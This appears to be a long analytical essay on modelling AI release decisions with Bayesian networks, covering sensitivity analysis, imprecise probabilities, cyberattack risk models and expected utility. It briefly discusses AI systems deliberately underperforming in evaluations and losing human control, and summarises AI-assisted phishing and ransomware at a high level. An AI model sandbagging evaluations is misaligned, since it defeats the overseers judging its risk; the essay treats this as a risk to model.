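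A doctor might treat for a stage that is less likely but more dangerous, so knowing the most likely stage does not settle the decision. A release model needs the range of input values over which the best option stays best. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) shows how to calculate that range for an influence diagram with a single decision that comes before any observation, such as the developer's choice without a test. Software can also skip many entries. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) notes that the graph alone shows which entries could affect the output.

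### Errors that occur together

One-way analysis varies a single input and holds the rest fixed, so it can miss errors that matter only in combination. For example, restricted release is still best if only one estimate is too high, whether the probability of the fault is 0.016 instead of 0.02 or the monitoring fails 16% of the time instead of 20%. But if both are too high by these amounts, full release is best.

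Two-way analysis varies two inputs together and finds the best option for each combination. In the example, let p be the fault probability and L the average loss when a faulty system meets its trigger, currently 1,040. If the trigger probabilities and benefits stay fixed, full release is best when p × L is below 15, and holding back is best when it is above 40. The current value is 20.8. Cutting either the fault probability or the monitoring's failure rate by 20% leaves p × L above 15, but cutting both by 20% reduces it to 13.5, which makes full release the best option.

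Maps of this kind become impractical with many uncertain inputs. Variance-based analysis instead lets all the inputs vary at once, each over its own distribution, and divides up the resulting variance in the output. For an input x and an output f, the two usual measures are:

effect of x alone = Var(E(f | x)) / Var(f)

total effect of x = E(Var(f | all other inputs)) / Var(f)

The analyst calculates the effect of x alone by averaging the output over the other inputs and measuring how much that average varies with x. The total effect also includes the variance that x causes in combination with other inputs. The two measures are equal if the output is the sum of one part that depends only on x and another that doesn't depend on x.

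Suppose the developer treats the three experts' answers as equally likely for each input, and treats the two inputs as independent. The probability of the fault alone then explains 55% of the variance in the probability of uncontained harm, and the monitoring's failure rate alone explains 24%. The remaining 21% comes from the interaction between the two inputs. An input's total effect includes this interaction, so the total effects are 76% for the probability of the fault and 45% for the monitoring's failure rate.

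Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, applied these measures to a network with 55 uncertain entries, built from a European survey about the pandemic. The entry with the second-highest sensitivity value explained only about 0.01% of the variance. The rank correlation between sensitivity value and total effect was 0.46. The calculation took seconds at most for this network and seven others.

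Their ranking assumes that every uncertain entry has a variance of 0.02, which suits ordinary events better than rare failures. A probability with a mean of 0.02 can have a variance of at most 0.0196, so the developer would have to use its experts' ranges instead. The method also requires independent inputs, but the experts' answers about the fault and the monitoring aren't independent. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* presents an earlier method by the same researchers that accepts correlated inputs, but it ranks the influence of observations, not table entries.

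An input can explain most of the variance and still be irrelevant to the decision. If every plausible fault probability were above 0.0385, the developer would hold back no matter which one was right. Value of information avoids this problem because it is zero unless learning the input could change the developer's choice. If the developer starts from the arithmetic means, learning which expert is right about the fault would be worth 2.75, and learning which is right about the monitoring would be worth 1.36.

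### Errors in the structure

The analyses so far change the numbers but keep the arrows. Suppose the analyst had left out the arrow from the fault to the monitoring and used the 1% failure rate measured on fault-free systems. The expected utilities would then be:

EU(full release) = 10 − 0.01 × (0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,000) = 9.0

EU(restricted release) = 4 − 0.002 × (0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,000) = 3.8

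Full release wins easily. The missing arrow raises its score by 9.4, from −0.4.

Varying the numbers in this network would not expose the mistake. For restricted release to become best, the probability of the fault would have to exceed 0.15, which is higher than all three experts' estimates, or the monitoring's failure rate would have to be 14 times the measured figure. An analyst might reasonably report that the decision was robust. To find the error, the analyst also has to add and delete arrows, starting with those between causes of failure and safeguards.

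Adding a second monitor makes full release the best choice if the two monitors miss incidents independently, but restricted release remains best if they miss the same ones. The decision switches at a combined failure rate of 0.141, so full release is best only if the second monitor catches at least about 30% of the incidents that the first one misses.

Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several models with different structures and comparing their results. They argue that agreement on the ranking of options can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk, and that disagreement shows which structural assumptions have the most effect. In the example, comparing the networks with and without the arrow would show that the decision depends on the arrow.

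Staging incidents on faulty systems would resolve the disagreement better than averaging the two networks, because it would show which one is right. Averaging would require the developer to guess at the weights, and the guess could change the decision. With equal weights, full release has an expected utility of 4.3 and restricted release 2.9. Restricted release is better only if the network with the arrow gets at least 69% of the weight.

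Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a mistake. Workshop participants suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues concede that such checks do not guarantee an accurate model. For example, the network without the arrow is wrong, but it gives the same best option for every expert.

### Networks with ranges instead of numbers

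If an expert can't give a single probability, the analyst can put a range in the table, and the output is then a range too. One standard network of this kind is the credal network, which *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes as a set of Bayesian networks that share a graph but have different probabilities.

In *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017), the analyst can enter symbols for unknown probabilities in the network's tables and add constraints, such as one probability being twice another. Software then searches for the highest and lowest possible output. It uses a mathematical solver to check whether any permitted values would push the output past a given level, and halves the search range after each check.

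Their main case is a nuclear arms inspection. A host nation presents a boxed object that it says is a nuclear weapon, and inspectors may not look inside. They use a device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or red light. The host supplies a pool of these devices, and the inspectors take some unused ones away to check for tampering. A cheating host could tamper with devices, put a substitute radioactive source in the box, or do both.

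Nobody has data on which method a cheating host would choose, so Beaumont and Huth let the three methods have any positive probabilities that add up to 1. The overall probability that the inspectors find tampering then ranges from almost 0 to 0.197. The upper limit is useful because it holds for every mix of methods, given the rest of the network.

The conclusion that the chance of detection is insensitive to the probability of tampering alone goes too far. It is based on the finding that this probability can take almost any value while the chance of detection stays within 0.01 of its maximum, which is true only if nearly all the remaining probability goes to using both methods. If tampering alone and a substitute source alone each had a probability of one half, the chance of detection would be about half its maximum. An analyst has to check all the values in a range, because some may overturn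 a result that others preserve.

Beaumont and Huth also compared checking one device with checking five when the host is cheating. Depending on the inspectors' skill, checking five instead of one changed the chance of detection by anything from a 31 percentage point increase to a 7 point decrease. Checking one is better only if the inspectors are highly skilled when they check one and unskilled when they check five. The same inspectors would presumably do either job, so tying the two skill levels together would exclude this case.

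In another comparison, networks with pools of 10 and 20 devices always supported the same decision if the inspectors needed a probability of tampering above 0.2592 before acting. This is only because neither network ever gives a probability that high, so the inspectors would never act.

### When the ranges allow several options

In the release example, a range of 0.005 to 0.08 for the fault leaves all three options open. Several rules can narrow the choice:

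- Interval dominance rejects an option if its best possible score is below another option's worst.
- Maximality rejects an option if a single alternative beats it at every permitted probability.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best one for at least one permitted probability, as *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) sets out.
- Gamma-maximin picks the option with the best worst-case score.

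*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that interval dominance is quick to apply but may leave too many options. Suppose new evidence narrows the probability of the fault to between 0.016 and 0.03. Full release then scores between −5.6 and 1.68, and restricted release between 0.88 and 2.34. Interval dominance rejects holding back but keeps the other two options because their scores overlap. But restricted release scores higher than full release at every probability in the range, so maximality and E-admissibility leave only restricted release.

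Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree as well. If the benefit of restricted release were 1.9 instead of 4, it would not be the best option at any probability, so E-admissibility would reject it. Full release would beat it when the fault was unlikely, and holding back would beat it when the fault was likely. Maximality would still keep it if the range of probabilities were wide enough that neither alternative beat it throughout.

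With the original range of 0.005 to 0.08, a developer using gamma-maximin would hold back, because restricted release could score −4.32. The developer could instead minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen option's score and the best available score. It would then choose restricted release, whose largest regret is 4.32, compared with 7.40 for holding back and 31.60 for full release. The ranges don't determine which rule to use. The developer should report every option that remains, name the rule it used to choose between them, and look for evidence that would eliminate one.

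Ranges of this kind are still uncommon in practice. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) leaves imprecise probability out of its main classification because it focuses on methods in common operational use. A developer that submits a network with ranges may therefore have to explain the method to its regulator.

### Keeping track as the system changes

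An analysis done once will go out of date, because new evidence changes which inputs matter. In the cancer network, 206 of the 932 entries influenced the result before any patient data came in. With data from individual patients, the number rose as high as 826.

The developer can keep a log with each input's source, plausible range and switching values, along with the observation that would reopen the decision. For the restricted release in the example, part of the log might look like this:

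| Input and current value | Source | Range | Switching values | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fault, 0.02 | three experts | 0.005 to 0.08 | 0.0144 and 0.0385 | evidence at least 2 times as likely with the fault as without it, or 1.4 times as likely without it |
| Monitoring's failure rate in faulty systems, 0.2 | one engineer | 0.08 to 0.34 | 0.141 and 0.394 | fewer than 2 or more than 10 misses in 20 staged incidents |
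| Chance of a trigger under restricted release, 0.1 | experts | none recorded | 0.192 | customers using the system for tasks outside the agreed range |
| Cost of uncontained harm, 5,000 | the developer's value judgement | 2,500 to 25,000 | 3,550 and 9,800 | a new group of customers with more to lose, such as hospitals |

The developer should supply the missing range for the trigger, because doubling that input would make holding back the best decision.

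Weak evidence would be enough to change the decision about the fault. For example, the suspiciously spotless test record described earlier would raise the probability of the fault to 0.039, just enough to make holding back the best choice.

The developer can work out in advance which release option each result of the monitoring test would favour. The engineer's judgement is treated as equivalent to 15 earlier observations with 3 misses, and the test results are added to these. If the monitoring misses one of 20 staged incidents, the estimated failure rate is 4/35 = 0.114, and full release becomes the best option. If it misses two, the estimate is 5/35 = 0.143, and restricted release remains best by a narrow margin. The developer should write these rules down before running the test, and record its estimates before calculating the switching values. Otherwise, someone who wants a release could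 see how far an estimate has to change and then argue for that change.

Each switching value holds only while the other inputs stay the same. After two misses in 20 staged incidents, the switching value for the fault rises from 0.0144 to 0.0198, so a fall from 0.02 to just below 0.0198 would make full release best. The developer therefore has to recalculate every row after any update.

*Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* recommends archiving each version of a network and recording the history of important design decisions. It also borrows regression testing from software engineering to check that a change has not made the network perform worse than before. For a release model, the developer could rerun the three experts' estimates and the deleted-arrow case after each revision, and ask for an explanation whenever the best option changes.

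The log has to include benefits as well as risks. Suppose a new version of the system doubles the benefits to 20 for full release and 8 for restricted release, while the probabilities and losses stay the same. The switching values for the fault double to 0.029 and 0.077. The estimate of 0.02 is now below the lower switching value, so full release becomes the best option.

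## Risk networks built for AI systems so far

The main networks that researchers have built for AI-assisted cyberattacks estimate expected damage or the chance of crossing a limit. Unlike the release example, which has a decision, a benefit and a utility for every outcome, these networks include no decision or benefit, so someone else has to work out what the estimates imply for a release. They do quantify harm, which is necessary for a release decision.

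### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a general method for estimating risks from AI. In a companion report the same month, Murray and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. (Later papers cite the companion report as Barrett and colleagues.) The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
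3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, in practice benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as AI systems reach higher scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team started from lists that allow 560 combinations. It kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. It graded attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states).

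| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | data theft with bought passwords; breaking into networks and selling the access |
| OC3 | flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | espionage against governments and defence firms |

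Every model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The steps are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, so an attack succeeds only if every included step does. When a step can be done in several ways, an OR gate represents methods that an attacker can try one after another. Another kind of gate represents methods that rule each other out, such as sending data through a hidden network channel or having an insider carry it out on a USB stick.

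### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The attackers get in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, then steal the company's data and encrypt it. They demand payment both for unlocking the data and for not publishing it, which is known as double extortion.

The network begins with two nodes for scores on Cybench and BountyBench, which were chosen from 24 candidate benchmarks. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking exercises. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Most of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for marking.

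To convert scores into levels of capability, the team first ranked Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken on each. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked its tasks and an expert checked part of the ranking. The team then picked five tasks from each benchmark to represent five levels. The best Cybench result in October 2025 was 55%, which the team took to mean that the system could do every task up to one called Labyrinth Linguist. This assumes that a system that can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones.

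For each level, the experts then assumed that the chosen task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do, and estimated how an attacker with full access to that system would fare. The link between solving an exercise and robbing a company comes entirely from their judgement.

The figures for a world without AI are based on somewhat more data. The team used police and government reports, security companies' publications, news coverage and case studies. But attackers seldom publicize their failures, and victims often keep quiet, so even the ordinary success rate of a single step is hard to find. One expert reviewed each model, and the team typically accepted the expert's suggested changes.

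The calculation itself is simple. The numbers below are invented, and the chance of success has four steps.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 | 1.25 times |
| Chance of success | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.054 | 2.7 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
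| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $97.2 million | 4.86 times |

No input rises by more than half, but expected damage rises almost fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts overestimate all seven inputs by 10%, the result is nearly twice what it should be.

In the real models, each input is a distribution, and the simulation draws from all of them many times. For the ransomware scenario with AI, the average damage simulated from the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three quarters of the individual results, because a minority of very bad draws supplied much of the total. Expected utility depends on that average, so it depends heavily on the upper ends of the experts' ranges.

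### What the nine models found

With AI systems of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues divided each increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the invented case, the higher chance of success accounts for ln 2.7 / ln 4.86, or 63%, of the increase.

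Expected damage fell in two models, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Part of the reason is a judgement that current AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way or mislead them. The rest looks like an artefact. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the method takes the average of an estimate to be:

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 21, giving an average of 5. If the estimate with AI is 2, 2.5 and 4, the best guess is a quarter higher, but the average drops to 2.7 only because the range is narrower. The team found that the estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the originals. Someone deciding on a release could mistake a resulting drop in the average for evidence that AI reduces the harm.

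Apart from the one ransomware scenario, all the figures for attacks with AI came from five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the models, AI brings many more successful ransomware attacks on small companies and few more on large ones, which would mean that criminals aren't moving up to bigger targets. But the large-company model is one of the two in which expected damage fell, so the contrast may come from Claude's estimates.

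The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems right. The list of factors and reasons is more durable than the numbers, and another group could reuse it with new estimates.

### The Berkeley phishing network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, sketches a network that estimates whether a risk has become intolerable. The network's final node might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The paper's sample threshold is an AI-driven shift in attackers' methods that either outpaces defenders' ability to prevent attacks and recover from them, or changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically.

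They break this statement down until they reach measurable variables, using phishing as the example. One node, the growth in phishing attacks due to AI, has four possible states. It may depend on how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well current filters detect phishing. This network includes defences, whereas the nine models estimate what attackers could do if defences don't improve.

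The paper collects evidence that could inform such nodes:

- In one experiment, a fully automated system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54% clicked on the link. Human experts did about as well, and ordinary phishing messages got 12%.
- In another, researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 to build phishing websites. It took 29 seconds on average to make a basic page, but they succeeded in only 31% of cases.
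- An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025.

The first result is fairly direct evidence of how persuasive AI messages can be, although a click does not necessarily lead to a loss. The second concerns a model that was already old when the paper appeared. The third is the hardest to use because the network needs the volume of phishing with and without AI tools under otherwise similar conditions. The counts instead compare phishing before and after the tools became common, and much else changed in those five years. The researchers also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

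Where data are missing, the network would start from expert estimates, each given the weight of some number of imaginary observations. The paper presents the nodes as an illustration and doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

The label "intolerable" partly serves as a utility. The network's builder must decide which combinations of states deserve it, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a question for society, not statistics. But the label ignores the benefits of release, so a network of this kind would give the same warning about a system that prevents thousands of deaths as about an equally risky one that writes advertising copy.

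### Loss of human control

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method fits loss of control least well, because its third step has no obvious meaning there. There is no record of AI systems escaping human control in a world without AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on also said that nothing like MITRE ATT&CK exists for loss of control. Groups that model it therefore have no common list of steps to start from.

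The 2016 model of pathways to superintelligence catastrophe was an early attempt at a risk network for AI. In a more recent framework, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) look for hazards by examining an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of life it could affect. Murray and colleagues think this method generates scenarios systematically but could produce an overwhelming number to choose from.

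The framework then rates likelihood and severity in bands that each span orders of magnitude. Bands can express very rough knowledge without false precision, but they may be too wide to identify the best option. In the release example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 contains both switching values for the probability of the fault, so any of the three options could still be best.

### Independence, benchmarks and coverage

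Jackson and colleagues compare the cyberattack models with the Berkeley network, drawing on the workshop's 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors built one or the other, so the criticisms come partly from the modellers themselves. This makes the weaknesses they admit more believable, but the paper is not an outside review.

The participants did not agree on a formalism, and most seem to have stopped looking for a single one. Whether a system has crossed a limit is a different question from which safeguard would help most, and the paper suggests that using one network for both may give poor answers to each.

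The paper objects to independence assumptions. Abilities tend to come together, so an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has four independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.0625. Suppose instead that the AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance at every step, or weak, with a 0.1 chance. Each step still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.33, about five times as often.

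The objection overstates the problem for the nine models. The experts estimate the chance of success at each step for a given benchmark score, which already separates strong systems from weak ones, and they are asked to assume that the previous step succeeded. A smaller problem remains, because conditioning on the previous step alone is enough only if success there implies success at every earlier step, and that may not be true when the steps are not in chronological order. Murray and colleagues also concede that they ignore any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier crimes should attract more criminals.

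Benchmarks are a more serious weakness. Workshop participants regarded them as evidence that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios rely on it. Once AI systems can do every task in a benchmark, its node stays in the top state and can't distinguish a new system from the previous one. The modellers then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates.

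Evaluators may also underestimate a system, because they didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities or because it deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to the network, since it would affect all the scenarios at once. Suppose the expected damage is $97 million at the measured level of capability and $500 million at the next level up. A one in five chance that the true level is the higher one raises the expected damage to about $178 million.

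The last structural problem is coverage. Many of the participants' concerns suggested that current models give lower bounds on risk, because they include only some scenarios. The nine models also set the leak probability to zero, so they leave out any route to success that nobody listed. But they assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and has complete access to its dangerous capabilities, which raises the estimates. With errors in both directions, the estimates aren't reliable as lower or upper bounds. This may not matter much for ranking safeguards, as long as the errors affect all of them alike, but it matters a great deal for a release decision, which depends on the size of the harm relative to the benefit.

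### Checking the models against events

A model of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against past cases, the way a flood model can be checked against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues say that the workshop did not resolve this problem. Even for common cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage done, so a model could match one set of figures but not another.

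A period without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Ten years without one favours a yearly chance of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 by a factor of only 2.6, and AI systems change too fast for those ten years to count as one experiment.

So far, the modellers have mostly checked whether different estimates agree. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's estimates based on each benchmark were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. In another test, the estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. The modellers acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

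They also suggest watching for effects large enough to show up in ordinary crime statistics. One of their models predicts a substantial increase in double-extortion attacks per attacker once AI systems can do everything in BountyBench. This prediction is falsifiable, but criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for double extortion and now increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If others follow, the number of double-extortion attacks could fall while AI makes the attackers more dangerous.

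Experiments on single steps look more promising. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system and compare their results on a task with those of people who work without it. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before the results of such studies are known. The studies would need about 290 people in each group to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards. The volunteers also wouldn't be criminals, and a correct prediction for one step provides little evidence about the number of attackers or the damage they do.

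*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adapts seven validity tests from earlier work on Bayesian networks. In some of them, experts judge whether the structure looks right and whether it leaves out anything important. The most demanding test checks whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. One possible incident for this test is the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But anyone who builds a network now already knows about that campaign and may include the nodes that make it look predictable, so a fair test can only use incidents that happen after the network is finished.

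Combining several models doesn't solve this problem. Weather forecasters average their models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, which Jackson and colleagues hold up as an example. They can do this because they learn every day which models were right. There is no such record for rare AI harms, so the weights would be another set of expert judgements.

Workshop participants favoured publishing a model's general structure but restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted bodies, since the details could help attackers. This secrecy makes outside checks harder, because someone who sees only the structure can notice a missing arrow but can't calculate a switching value (the parameter value at which the preferred decision changes).

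### What a release model would need

Arce and colleagues' software-release model with competitors includes much that the AI risk networks lack, but it omits most of their features.

| Model | What it calculates | Release option | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cyberattack models | expected damage per year | none | none | economic damage from one kind of attack |
| Berkeley phishing network | probability that a risk is intolerable | none | none | a category, without a value |
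| Software release with competitors | expected profit | time and price | sales revenue | costs that the company pays |

To turn one of the cyberattack models into a release model, an analyst would first add a node for the release decision, with an arrow to attackers' access. In the current models, attackers already have access to the AI system, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying a downloadable version. A restricted release would give fewer attackers access, and the developer's monitoring might catch some of those who still had it. Access and monitoring each need a node with its own chance of failure.

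The analyst would also have to change the baseline. The nine models measure damage against a world in which attackers get no help from AI, but attackers would still have other AI systems if this one were held back. In the invented ransomware case, damage is $20 million a year without AI and $97.2 million with the new system. If rival systems already raise it to $80 million, the new release adds $17.2 million, not $77.2 million.

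The benefits of releasing an AI system with these skills include helping defenders find and repair weaknesses. Suppose these benefits are worth $30 million a year, and the decision maker is risk-neutral and cares only about money. Compared with holding back, release is worth 30 − 17.2 = $12.8 million if the rival systems exist and 30 − 77.2 = −$47.2 million if they don't, so the best option depends on what attackers could get elsewhere.

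Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, for simplicity, but note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The sabotage models would need a value for those deaths. A decision about a general-purpose system would also require adding up the harms from all the important scenarios, not just those from a single modeled scenario. The one-year horizon suits a system on the developer's own servers better than one that people can download and keep.

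The existing models could supply the figure for rival systems. An analyst would run the network once with the new system's benchmark scores and once with those of the best system already available, then take the difference in estimated damage. In the invented case, releasing the system is better than holding it back if the second run gives more than $67.2 million. But the experts gave estimates for only five levels of each benchmark. If two systems of similar ability fall into the same level, the new release will appear to add no damage unless the analyst interpolates between levels.

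## Expected utility, risk limits and safety cases as rules for release

With a release decision and benefits in the network, an analyst can tell the developer which option has the highest expected utility. People disagree about whether the developer should then choose that option. The argument for doing so, with the utilities stated openly, has three premises:

1. A release trades benefit against harm, whether or not anyone says so.
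2. Anyone whose choices under risk are consistent acts as if maximising expected utility.
3. Other people can check values that the decision maker has stated.

### Whether every release is a trade

Releasing a system risks harm, and holding it back gives up its benefits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said much the same when the company shelved a model in September 2026: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

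A director who votes for release may well be following a rule, with no exchange rate between harm and benefit in mind, and this limits what anyone can infer from the vote. If a board releases a system with a benefit of 10 and a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, the decision implies only that the disaster counts for less than 5,000 on the same scale.

But suppose the same board holds back another system with the same benefit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same disaster. That decision implies a loss of more than 10,000, so no single value for the loss is consistent with both decisions. The board may have a good reason for treating the two systems differently, but it may never notice that it needs one unless somebody works out the implied values.

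### Whether consistency requires expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is about a single decision maker, and a release usually needs the agreement of several. Suppose three directors rank the options like this:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | full release | restricted release | holding back |
| Two | restricted release | holding back | full release |
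| Three | holding back | full release | restricted release |

Two of the three directors prefer full release to restricted release, two prefer restricted release to holding back, and two prefer holding back to full release. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so no set of utilities can represent them. The board has to agree on utilities or let someone set them.

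Sensible people also break one of the conditions individually. Many would take $3 million for certain over an 80% chance of $4 million, but would take a 20% chance of $4 million over a 25% chance of $3 million. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, which under the condition shouldn't change the preference. The usual defence of the condition is that people who break it don't stick to their plans. Someone who chose the gamble on $4 million in the second pair would want to switch to the certain $3 million after learning that the 75% chance of nothing had not come up. A developer that decides today what it will do after a test next month needs a plan it will still want to follow then.

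This is a good argument for using expected utility once a decision maker has settled on utilities. It doesn't establish which utilities to use, since a developer that counts only its own losses can satisfy all the conditions.

### Whether stated values can be checked

Once the developer has assigned a figure of 5,000 to uncontained harm, a critic can calculate that restricted release remains the best option until that figure reaches 9,800, and can argue about whether it should be that high. A critic cannot do this with an overall judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

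One objection is that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises this concern and also warns that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to capture in estimates at all. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses order-of-magnitude bands to avoid false precision.

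When such bands are too wide to identify the best option, as they can be in the release example, the analyst should report that the evidence is inconclusive. Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't help, because one reader may take a "sufficiently low" risk to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, engineers must instead produce observations, measurements or tests that someone else can check, such as the strength of the hull at a given depth. This works for the hull because engineers know what it has to withstand and can measure whether it does. Submarine engineers do use probabilities where such evidence doesn't exist, as with new lithium-ion batteries, and an advanced AI system is much more like those batteries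 than the hull.

A more worrying objection is that a developer can choose its inputs to get the answer it wants. In the example, a single input would have to fall by almost 30% to make full release the best option. But the developer could get the same result by lowering the probability of the fault, the monitoring's failure rate and the loss assigned to uncontained harm by 11% each, and none of those changes would look dishonest.

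A developer can slant a written argument just as easily, and a written argument contains no figures for a critic to change back. Recording the inputs before calculating the result, and having outsiders supply some of them, makes manipulation harder. But the third premise fails if the developer keeps its utilities secret, because outsiders can't check them. That premise supports publishing a model much more strongly than using one in private.

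### People who bear the risk without the benefit

Suppose uncontained harm would kill 5,000 people in a single town of 50,000, where nobody uses the system. Under full release, the chance of this in a given year is 1 in 500. If everyone knows which town it would be, each resident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by it that year. If any of 1,000 such towns is equally likely to be hit, each resident's chance is 1 in 5 million.

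Both cases have 10 expected deaths and equally bad possible outcomes, so an expected utility based on outcomes is the same for both. Many people would still object far more strongly to putting the whole risk on one known town. A defender of expected utility could give extra weight to harm in places that get no benefit, but that would still treat a known town and a random one alike. A limit on the risk to any one person does distinguish them. With a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, for example, the developer could not release the system if the town were known but could if it were random.

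Some people also think that nobody should trade some kinds of harm for benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic damage, deaths and violations of rights may seem impossible to add up on one scale. Refusing to accept any chance of such a harm would rule out almost every release, since hardly any system has a zero chance of contributing to a death. People who hold this view therefore need to say how small a chance they would ignore. They can do so without deciding how much benefit would justify the harm, because a ceiling on probability stays the same however large the benefit is. This position is coherent, but expected utility with finite values can't represent it.

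### Rare extremes and missing failures

Now suppose a board member points out a one-in-a-million chance that full release leads to a loss of 10 million, which on the developer's scale is as bad as ten million deaths. The expected loss is 10, enough to cancel the whole benefit of full release. If restricting the release makes this event five times less likely, as it does the trigger, the expected utility of restricted release falls by 2, from 1.92 to −0.08, and holding back becomes the best option. If the chance were one in ten million, which nobody has the evidence to distinguish from one in a million, restricted release would be worth 1.72 and would still be best.

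It gets worse if larger losses are only proportionally less likely. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing 100 million subtracts another 10 from full release, and so does a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing a billion. The total then depends on where the analyst stops. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and none of the usual ways out is entirely satisfactory:

- The analyst can cap the size of a loss, but then a disaster above the cap counts no more than one at the cap.
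- The analyst can ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But anyone can divide a one-in-a-million disaster into ten versions, each with a chance of one in ten million, and so push all of them below it.
- The analyst can look for equally extreme benefits, such as a small chance that the system helps to stop a pandemic. These may cancel the extreme losses, but which side is larger is also a guess.

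Leaving out the extreme event is also a guess, because it sets the event's probability at zero. The developer should report the result with and without the event. If the best option changes, the board can see that the decision depends on a single unsupported number.

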